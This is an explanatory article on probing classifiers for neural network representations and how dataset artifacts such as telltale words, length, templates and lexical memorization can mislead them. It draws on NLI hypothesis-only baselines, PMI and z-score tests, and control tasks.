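# Word, Length and Template Artifacts in Probing Datasets

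## How a probe works and how its dataset can mislead it

A neural network that processes text turns each word or piece of a word (a *token*) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that transform them. Some networks also produce a single vector for a whole sentence. A vector that a network produces for a word, a token or a whole text is called a *representation* or, in a language model, also an *activation*. The entries of the vector are not labelled, so nobody can tell by looking at them whether they record, say, that a sentence is about the past or that a review is favourable.

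A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a neural network's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. The researcher runs labelled texts through a trained network, saves the vectors and fits the classifier to predict the label from the vector alone. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points inside a network. The property that the labels are supposed to represent, such as tense or sentiment, is the *target property*.

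Most probes are linear, and the usual choice for a yes/no label is logistic regression. For a representation h and a label y, the probe computes

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a vector with one weight for each entry of h, b is a single number, and σ squeezes any score into the range between 0 and 1. The probe answers "yes" when w · h + b is above zero, so it amounts to a flat boundary through the space of vectors, with w as the direction at right angles to it. Training picks the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy over the n training examples,

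L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

which grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The target property appears nowhere in this loss. Only the labels do, and any direction in the vectors that helps to predict them will lower it.

For a well-known tense probe, described in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) took sentences from a corpus of books, labelled each by the tense of its main verb, and trained classifiers to predict the label from the sentence vectors of several networks. They used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers of past and present, so guessing scores 50%. They also kept the main verbs of the test sentences out of the training sentences so that a classifier couldn't just learn which verbs are past.

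### The usual reading of a high score

Conneau and colleagues wrote that if the classifier succeeds, the network is "storing readable tense information" in its vectors. Researchers still commonly interpret success this way. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes a language model for signs of errors in its input, describes linear decodability as the "standard operationalisation" of the claim that a model has encoded a feature. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) found that researchers took good performance as evidence of a representation's quality, readability or extractability, often without defining these terms precisely.

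A low probe score is weak evidence that the representation lacks the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can miss information that a non-linear probe recovers.

A probe's high score should be compared with a stronger baseline than guessing. One common baseline is an *untrained encoder*, a network with the same architecture but random weights. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still read a good deal from it. When Alain and Bengio probed a network for handwritten digits before any training, its random layers had already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Klindt (2026) argues more generally in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that, in the limit, any sufficiently rich set of features, including random ones, allows a linear readout. How much a probe can read from an untrained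 network varies. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes for 164 concepts had a median accuracy of 0.653 on the untrained network and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, so training clearly made the concepts' labels easier to predict. The comparison doesn't show whether the probes read the intended concepts or other features that occur with them, because training may make both easier to read.

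The other comparison, a *text-only baseline*, removes the network and uses a classifier trained only on surface features of the text, such as word counts or length. Conneau and colleagues ran two such baselines on their tense data. A classifier given only the length of the sentence reached 56.5% accuracy, and one given only which words the sentence contained reached 77.7%. So a classifier could get about three quarters of the answers right without a sentence encoder or any information about which verb was the main one.

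It relied on cues. A *cue* is any feature of the text, such as a word, its length or its layout, that helps to predict the label. In the tense data, the useful cues were other verbs. A sentence that contains "lied" or "announced" probably has a past-tense main verb too, since writers tend to stay in one tense. This is a regularity of English, and Conneau and colleagues did not count it as a flaw in their data. An *artifact* is a cue that predicts the label because of how somebody built the dataset, not because of the target property. Artifacts can be hard to distinguish from other cues, and doing so properly requires a statistical definition, but clear examples are easy to make up.

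### An invented example

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 positive reviews, mostly from a cinema website, and 1,000 negative reviews, mostly from a shop. As a result, the word "film" appears in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. The word is an artifact of where the texts came from and has no bearing on whether the reviewer was pleased.

Suppose a probe reads only the word "film" from the vectors and answers "positive" whenever it is there. It gets 900 positive and 900 negative reviews right, or 90% of the 2,000. A test set drawn from the same two websites will give the same 90%, however large it is and however carefully the researcher separates it from the training data. On a new test set where "film" appears in half of the positive and half of the negative reviews, the probe gets 500 of each right and scores 50%, as it would at any other rate that is the same for both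 labels. A probe that reads sentiment keeps its score on the new set. If that score was also 90%, the original test score could not have distinguished the two probes.

A *shortcut* is a probe's reliance on an artifact in place of the target property. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to establish the wider use of the word in machine learning. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on systematically different data. Its toy example is similar to the film reviews. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when position no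 longer predicted shape.

### Three conditions for a shortcut

A shortcut needs three things to hold at once:

1. The cue goes with the label in the data.
2. The vectors carry the cue in a form that the probe can read.
3. The probe uses it.

Geirhos and colleagues similarly distinguish a shortcut opportunity, which exists in the dataset, from the decision rule a system learns. Probing adds a step between the two, because the probe receives vectors rather than the text itself.

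You can check whether the cue goes with the label by counting or by running a text-only baseline. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes scored above 98% on test data built in the same way as the training data, while a classifier that saw only words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on similar data. These scores show that the probes could have relied on surface features, but it takes further experiments to show that they did.

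Whether the vectors carry the cue depends on the network and on the *readout position*, which is the token, or the average over tokens, from which the probe takes its vector. Averaging word vectors discards their order. Conneau and colleagues found that a classifier on such averages did no better than chance at telling intact sentences from sentences with two neighbouring words swapped, so a cue that lay purely in word order could not have become a shortcut there. Vectors usually do carry plain surface features, though. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of models that process diagrams, a probe was meant to find the node marked A and report its colour. On some patches of the image, it reached 100% accuracy by reporting the colour of whatever node the patch contained. The remedy was to add diagrams without a node A, for which the right answer was "not applicable".

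Whether the probe uses the cue is the hardest of the three to settle, partly because a probe can use several features at once. Suppose the vectors in the film example carry two readable numbers. One is +1 if the text contains "film" and −1 otherwise. The other is +1 or −1 for the network's own estimate of the sentiment, which agrees with the label 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the word. With enough data, logistic regression learns weights of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for the word and ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 for the sentiment. When the two disagree, the probe follows the word because its weight is larger. It therefore scores 90% on the original test and 50% on the balanced one. The vectors still carry sentiment at 80%, and a probe trained on balanced data would have found it.

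If the sentiment estimate is right 95% of the time, its weight rises to about 2.94, and the probe follows it whenever it conflicts with the word. The probe then scores 95% on both test sets while still giving the word a weight of 2.20, so a steady score does not mean that the probe ignores the artifact. A probe's score can also fall to 50% even though the network represents sentiment.

A probe can use an artifact even when the target property alone would be enough for a perfect score. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that the property's features and the other features occupy separate entries of the vector, and that the property's features alone separate the two labels completely. They then train a probe to maximise the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the examples nearest to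 it. Under mild conditions, logistic regression on perfectly separable data ends up at the same solution if training runs long enough. If the other features correlate with the label on just those nearest examples, giving them some weight widens the margin, so the trained probe uses them even though they don't improve its training accuracy. The proof covers an idealised case, but its assumptions make it as easy as possible for a probe to rely on the property alone.

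Experiments on real networks give similar results. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 objects, such as horses and buildings, on the vectors of an image network. For each object, they collected pictures that the probe had wrongly accepted as containing it, and used them as the positive examples for a second probe, which was therefore trained without any pictures of the object. The second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The weight vectors of the two were also alike, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction), higher than the 0.44 between the probes for a sink and a toilet. Much of the ordinary probes' accuracy therefore seems to have come from the objects' surroundings.

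Braun (2026) writes in *Excess Separability* that probes used to separate two sets of texts "will use anything that separates them". His example is a probe meant to detect whether a text was in a language model's training data. Several common test collections for this task separate the two groups by publication date, and classifiers with no access to the model can tell the groups apart by topic and style. One published probe scored 69.8 on such a collection, on a scale where 50 is chance, but only 54.0 and 51.9 on texts from a single dataset. The models also differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

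### Three claims that people often merge

"The probe found an artifact" can mean at least three things: the dataset contains an artifact, the probe uses it, or the network itself uses it, in the sense that the feature affects the network's output. None of these claims implies the next, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Counts and text-only baselines can show whether the dataset contains an artifact. Finding out whether the probe uses it requires testing the probe, for instance on data where the artifact no longer goes with the label. Finding out whether the network uses it requires changing something inside the network, or in its input, and observing the output.

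In the film example, the probe relies on "film" because of a flaw in its dataset, regardless of how the network represents sentiment. The network may represent sentiment well, and it may give "film" no special role when it predicts the next word or rates a review. The probe's training, not the network's, determines which direction in the network's vectors the probe uses.

A probe can correctly recover a property that the network does not use for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task because it never varied. Probes still recovered tense from the sentence vectors with about 78% to 83% accuracy, almost the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Most of this came from the pretrained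 word vectors the networks started with, which already contained tense information that training did not remove. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that probing a current language model shows what one can decode from a representation, but not whether the model uses it. They add that for some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model uses it. A safety filter has to flag dangerous inputs, and a probe that does so reliably is useful even if the model ignores the feature the probe reads. That seems right, but the probe's own reliance on an artifact then matters more, because a filter that works by spotting the word "film" will fail as soon as the inputs change.

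### The families of cues

Belinkov noted in 2021 that the effect of a probing dataset's size and composition had received little study. The cues that have since misled probes are mostly ordinary features of the text. The simplest are single words. If a verb or noun occurs mainly with one label, the probe learns the word. Length and position can also reveal the label if the texts with one label are longer, or if the probe takes its vector from a later token in them. Many datasets are made from *templates*, fixed sentence or prompt frames whose slots a researcher fills to make many examples. If each label has its own frame, the frame reveals the label. Topic is a less localized cue because it is spread across many words. If harmful requests are about weapons and harmless ones about cooking, a probe can do well by detecting the subject matter without detecting harm.

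## When a correlation between a cue and a label counts as an artifact

Much of the early work on artifacts used datasets for *natural language inference*. In this task a system reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). Because the label describes how the two sentences relate, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label, unless the hypotheses contain cues that correlate with the label.

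### Classifiers that never see the premise

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 550,000 such pairs. Its premises are photo captions. Crowd workers read each caption and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely not true. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

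In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each one. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common label scores 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on each MultiNLI test set.

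In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural version of this check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their classifier scored 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always giving the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one dataset generated from templates, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used both sentences.

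The finding has held up. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 61.6% on SNLI for a small pretrained model given only the hypotheses, and 89.4% for the same model given both sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also predict the labels from the hypotheses alone when language models wrote them instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses probably share some patterns.

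A system can reason its way to an answer that a cue would also have given, so the 2025 paper goes too far when it more or less says that any system scoring below 61.6% on SNLI is relying on cues. Gururangan and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that full systems use the cues. They split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three full systems scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may exist because the second group is harder in other ways.

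### Finding the telltale words

To find out which words gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues computed the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. The ratio equals p(label | word) / p(label). PMI is zero when the word carries no information about the label, and positive when the label is more common among examples with the word than in the whole dataset.

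Raw PMI can overstate how strongly a rare word is associated with a label. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets the maximum PMI of log 3 ≈ 1.10. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The rare word's counts become 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls almost to zero.

The words at the top of their lists suggest how the crowd workers went about the job:

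- Entailed hypotheses contained general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", probably because workers replaced "dog", "guitar" and "beach" with something broader. "Animals" and "outdoors" both appear in the example from the instructions.
- Neutral hypotheses contained modifiers such as "tall" and "sad", and words such as "because" that introduce a reason. These add a plausible detail that the caption doesn't mention.
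- Contradictions contained "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also contained "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

Length was also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer, perhaps because workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption.

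Researchers still use PMI for this purpose. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies it to phrases of up to four tokens in a dataset about cause and effect, and finds that phrases such as "a cause for" predict the label.

### Should any single word predict the label?

The word "cat" is clearly an artifact when it predicts contradiction, but other words are harder to classify. "Amazing" predicts that a film review is positive, and it also seems to be part of what makes the review positive. The hypothesis-only test can't be used here, because a review is a single text with no premise to remove.

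Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position on such words. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Context can change what any word contributes. "Amazing" can appear under negation, in sarcasm or in a metaphor.
2. Someone who understands the language therefore works out the label from how the words combine, and doesn't base it on one word alone.
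3. A dataset that is supposed to test understanding should therefore give no credit for single words. With two labels, p(label | word) should be 0.5 for every word.

They call tasks that meet this condition *competency problems*, and they count every correlation between a single word and a label in such a task as spurious. They accept that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, and that someone who only wants to sort reviews should use that correlation. But they claim that it shows word frequencies in reviews and very little about a machine's ability to understand reviews.

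They also offer a simple model of how such correlations arise. In it, a person draws examples from a balanced pool and discards each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r. Among the remaining examples with that word, there are on average 1 − r negatives for every positive, so the share of positives is 1/(2 − r), or about 52.6% when r is 0.1. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the share back to 50%.

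To detect such a bias, they use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p is the share of them with the given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word were uninformative. Suppose a word occurs in 100 examples and 70 of them are labeled positive. With p₀ = 0.5, the numerator is 0.2 and the denominator is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so z = 4.

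An uninformative word would reach a z of 4 by luck only about 3 times in 100,000, so a z of 4 is strong evidence if you picked the word in advance. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so you'd expect roughly one to reach that z by luck. Gardner and colleagues divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 to correct for this, which raises the required z to almost 5. The word in the example would need 75 positives out of 100 to reach that threshold.

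PMI and z can rank words differently because PMI measures the strength of the association and z measures the amount of evidence for it. In the SNLI counts that Poliak and colleagues list, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurs 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. With p₀ = 1/3 for three labels, "Nobody" has the higher unsmoothed PMI (1.10 against 0.97), but "sleeping" has the higher z (about 12.1 against 10.2).

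Because z grows with the square root of n, tiny preferences become detectable in a large dataset. The bias of r = 0.1 gives a z of about 0.5 in 100 examples but 5.3 in 10,000. So Gardner and colleagues found far more suspicious words in SNLI than a PMI ranking would suggest. These included very common words, such as "for" and "to", which were associated with neutral, and "there", which was associated with entailment.

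They then checked whether a model trained on SNLI had picked up these weaker associations by giving it one-word inputs. For the 50 words with the highest z for a label, the model gave that label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher than for the 50 words with the lowest z. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

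Models do not always rely on the features that correlate with a label. *UNMASK* (2026) lists ten such features in MultiNLI and tests by intervention whether two kinds of model rely on them. Both kinds relied on six of the features, and only one kind relied on another three.

### Objections to the strict rule

The first premise is close to true, but Gardner and colleagues concede an exception. They ran their test on a task in which a system decides whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or to the noun before it. After "have", a phrase that starts with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun. They say that such correlations are not artifacts, because they reflect how English works. So a word can sometimes legitimately determine the answer, and their test can't distinguish these cases from artifacts.

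The third premise has drawn more criticism. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) examines what it would take to satisfy it. He uses sentences like "the pizza was delicious", with slots for a food, a verb phrase that can be negated ("wasn't") and an adjective, and asks when each slot would be uninformative about the sentiment.

For the food word to be uninformative, reviewers must not prefer pizza to sushi, which a dataset builder could arrange. For the verb phrase to be uninformative, negation must be equally common in praise and complaints. The condition for the adjective is harder to meet. If 10% of positive and 10% of negative sentences use negation, "delicious" and similar adjectives appear in 90% of the positive sentences and 10% of the negative ones. For these adjectives to be uninformative without changing the positive sentences, 90% of the complaints would have to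 take the form "the pizza wasn't delicious", but then "wasn't" would predict a complaint. All the words are uninformative only if people negate exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones, which nobody does. A more realistic grammar would add many more such constraints.

Eisenstein also shows that an uninformative word is not the same as an irrelevant one. In the perfectly balanced version of his example, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. In the version where reviewers like pizza, "pizza" predicts the label, but changing it to "sushi" leaves the sentiment as it was. He concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a word to be spurious in the causal sense, and that only knowledge of the task can settle whether it is. This seems right to me as a point about method as well as in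 the toy example, because a z-score doesn't measure what a word means.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object to balancing as the remedy. Suppose a training set has four texts: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label and the set passes the strict rule. A model can still memorize the pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Balancing pairs of words as well would fix this, but longer phrases would cause the same problem. If a builder balances every combination up to the length of the longest text, nothing is left for a model to learn from.

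They add that balancing can remove useful knowledge. A person who gets a gift is usually happy, and a reader who knows this can fill in what a text leaves out. A model trained on a dataset in which gifts make people happy exactly half the time would learn to ignore the connection between gifts and happiness.

This last point applies less strongly to probes. The network's weights stay fixed, so a probing dataset doesn't need to teach it anything, and a researcher can balance away a useful regularity to find out what the vectors contain. The argument about pairs and longer phrases applies to probes in full. Crude filtering can also create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if you delete every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses.

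### Genuine and spurious words

If statistics alone can't separate genuine cues from artifacts, people can try to. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a logistic regression on the word counts of sentences from film reviews. The words with large positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". Those with large negative weights included "boring" and "failure", but also "heavy" and "seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films. "Seagal" had a larger weight than "failure", so the size of a weight doesn't show whether a word is a genuine cue.

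Under one definition, a word's correlation with a label is genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. Two annotators sorted the strongly weighted words into genuine and spurious, and agreed on 96% of them. They labelled 174 of the film-review words genuine and 90 spurious.

Wang and Culotta also tried to automate the judgement. For each sentence containing a given word, they looked for another with a very similar context but without the word, and compared the labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review, and its match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", comes from a negative one. A phrase about the direction of "spielberg" is matched with one about the direction of "kevin", and both are positive. Averaged over many matches, the label differs when "refreshing" is absent but not when "spielberg" is.

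A classifier that used these comparisons and measures of match quality separated spurious from genuine words moderately well. Given one random word of each kind, it ranked the pair correctly 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. Many of its errors involved words too rare to have good matches.

Removing the spurious words from the review classifier improved performance on sentences where those words were associated with the wrong label, such as complaints about a Spielberg film, but reduced it where they were associated with the right one. The second kind of sentence was more common, so overall performance gradually fell. Judged only by an ordinary test score, the classifier would have looked better with the spurious words kept.

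### Three hard cases

A cue counts as an artifact if it predicts the label because of how the dataset was built. To decide whether it does, it helps to check whether changing the cue in a text changes the correct label, and whether the correlation would survive if the data were collected differently.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes the first check more exact with two probabilities from the theory of causation. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that, in a text with both the word and the label, replacing the word with another that fits would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that, in a text with neither, adding the word would produce the label. "Spielberg" scores low on both. "Not" often scores high on necessity for contradictions, because removing it usually removes the contradiction, but low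 on sufficiency, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

"Masterpiece" has a high z-score but isn't an artifact, because calling a film a masterpiece expresses positive sentiment. The word can still mislead a researcher. If the target property is the sentiment of the whole sentence, a probe that reads only "masterpiece" will get "far from a masterpiece" wrong. The dataset can include the word, but it also needs some sentences where the word is positive and the overall sentiment is not. The same probe would be adequate if the target property were only whether a text contains words of praise.

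If a word accompanies the property in all natural text, its correlation with the label is not an artifact by the definition above. One of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested asks whether the participants in an event were sentient. Their hypothesis-only classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different category of bias, because experts are people and campaigns are not, whoever builds the dataset. Grammar produces many such cues, because languages often mark tense or number on several words at once. A new sample of natural text will contain the same pairing, so someone has to write examples that separate the cue from the property to show which one the probe uses.

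Spielberg's films got good reviews, so a representative sample of movie reviews will contain a correlation between the word "Spielberg" and positive labels. The correlation is spurious in Wang and Culotta's sense because the name doesn't express praise, but it is an artifact only to the extent that the choice of reviews created or strengthened it. Either way, a test set with negative reviews of a Spielberg film would reveal whether a model relies on his name.

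A word may be tied to the property only by sampling, as "cat" is in SNLI. The correlation would probably disappear with fewer photos of dogs or different instructions.

"Not" and the other negations in SNLI don't fit clearly into any of these. Negation changes what a sentence means, so a system that ignored it would fail. But the crowd workers also tended to use it when they needed a contradiction, and according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the correlation doesn't appear in text that people produce under more natural conditions. So negation matters to the correct label of each example, but its correlation with contradiction across the dataset is still an artifact. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts don't make any particular example incorrect, so the problem is in the mix of examples. A list of forbidden words therefore can't identify artifacts,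 because the same word can be an artifact in one dataset and harmless in another.

### When the classifier reads vectors

All of this concerns words in a text. A probe never sees the words, and this changes what a dataset builder has to control.

The simple features for a classifier on word counts are the words, which you can test one by one, but for a linear probe any direction in the vectors is a simple feature. In the four-text example above, logistic regression on word counts learns weights of zero and can only guess. If a network combines neighbouring words as it processes them, its vectors may have a single direction that separates the two positive texts from the two negative ones, and a linear probe could then score 100%. That direction might represent sentiment, which the probe is meant to find, or it might represent the particular word pairs. You can't tell which from the fact that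 every individual word is balanced.

Vectors can also carry cues that a list of words would miss. Poliak and colleagues trained a classifier on vectors from a sentence encoder, though it was not strictly a probe because they trained the encoder too. On a dataset of paraphrases, it did better than always guessing the most common label, even though few frequent words predicted the label. They read samples of 50 hypotheses and found that 88% of those correctly classified as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those correctly classified as not entailed. The dataset's builders had created the not-entailed hypotheses by substituting a wrong word, which often made the sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier had apparently learned to detect this.

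A model's vectors can encode a cue even when it doesn't help predict the label. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some MultiNLI hypotheses so that it usually appeared with the neutral label, then trained a language model on the modified dataset. A linear probe detected "!!" in the model's vectors with 100% accuracy. When they trained the model on a balanced version, where "!!" didn't predict the label, the probe still scored 97.7%. But by a second measure, which accounts for how easily a probe learns the feature, balancing made the punctuation much harder to extract. Balancing had almost no effect on how well a probe detected word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which matters to the correct label. The probe scored 90.5% before balancing and 91.5% after.

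They also tried deleting the cue from the vectors by repeatedly finding a direction that reveals it and removing that direction. Deleting the punctuation did little harm. Deleting most of the information about word overlap sharply reduced the model's accuracy on the inference task, at least on the examples where overlap was misleading. They argue that the model needs overlap in combination with other features to work out the answer, so removing overlap damages the rest. If they are right, a researcher can't remove a cue of this kind from the vectors and then probe for the target property as though nothing else had changed.

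## Word identity in probes of grammar and meaning

Suppose a probe takes the vector for one word in a sentence and predicts the word's part of speech. The researcher hopes it will find a direction that separates nouns from verbs. But the vector usually also identifies the word, and most words have one usual part of speech. A probe that can recognise "dog" and has learned that "dog" goes with "noun" will nearly always label the word correctly. It works as a lookup table, and it would do just as well with labels unrelated to grammar, as long as each word always had the same label. Learning which label goes with a particular word, without learning the property in question, is called *lexical memorization*.

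A simple lookup table can score surprisingly well on tagging tasks. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) built one from a corpus of about 50,000 newspaper sentences with 45 part-of-speech tags. It gave each word the tag it had most often in the training data and scored 89.9%. The same method scored 71.6% on a harder task with 1,327 labels, called supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

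"Dog" is a noun no matter who builds the dataset, so the link between the word and its label isn't an artifact. But the dataset's design determines how often a probe needs more than that link to label a test item correctly. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) gives the example "The Met is closing soon", where "Met" is a museum and not the past tense of "meet". A researcher who probes the vector for "Met" wants to know whether the network has inferred this from "the" and "is". Few test items depend on context in this way. If most are common words that appear in training with the same label, a lookup table and a probe that uses contextual information get nearly the same score.

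### Probing networks that have learned nothing

Zhang and Bowman came across the problem while comparing training tasks. They trained LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time, on translation, language modelling and two other tasks. They then probed these networks for the two kinds of tag, using LSTMs with random weights as a baseline. The probe was a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small neural network with a layer of units between the input vector and the output. They trained the probe on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences.

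| Labels | Probe's training data | Lookup table | Untrained encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

(Accuracy in percent, from the first recurrent layer. The language model reads in both directions and had trained on 63 million sentences.)

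A network that had learned nothing about English came within 3 points of the language model on part of speech when all the data was used. With 1% of the data, it trailed the language model by 20 points and did worse than the lookup table.

Zhang and Bowman suggested that random weights mix information about neighbouring words into each word's vector, so a probe with enough examples can memorize which tags go with which combinations of words. A few hundred sentences don't contain enough combinations for that. They also contain fewer of the test words, which is why the lookup table's accuracy declines too, although Zhang and Bowman didn't vary word overlap separately from the amount of data.

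They tested their explanation by training probes to identify a word from the vector of another word a few places away. The probes did better on the untrained encoders than on any trained one, so the trained encoders' advantage in tagging can't come from encoding the neighbouring words better.

The test doesn't cover the word's own identity, which is the simplest thing to memorize. The strongest evidence on that point comes from the layer below, where each word has one fixed random vector. A probe on those vectors scored 90.2%, almost exactly the same as the lookup table, so it had learned the whole table.

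### Random labels as a control

An untrained encoder is an awkward baseline, because it differs from the trained one in more than its knowledge of language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the trained network and change the labels. For part of speech, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random tag for each *word type*, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, in proportion to how common the tags are in the real data.
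2. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word has that word's random tag, in the training and test sentences alike.
3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on the same vectors and the new labels. This is the *control task*.
4. Subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If "run" is randomly assigned the adjective tag, it keeps that tag whether it is a noun or a verb in its sentence, so grammar doesn't help predict the tag. The probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag, so it can't beat chance on words that weren't in the training data. A probe with high selectivity does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

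Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers. Besides part of speech, they probed for *dependency edges*, which link each word to the word it attaches to grammatically. For the control version, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: it always attaches to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix.

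| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part of speech, the linear probe and the large MLP are nearly tied on the real labels but more than 20 points apart on the random ones. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so a linear classifier must be able to identify most words from ELMo's vectors. On dependency edges, the large MLP was slightly more accurate on edges assigned by arbitrary rules than on grammatical ones.

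Researchers had usually tried to restrain large probes with dropout, which blanks out random parts of the input and hidden layers during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units did raise it, and lowered the score on the real task by 0.1 points. For dependency edges, the MLPs remained the most accurate probes even after tuning for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that some syntactic information isn't available to a bilinear probe. Always using the simplest probe would therefore miss that information.

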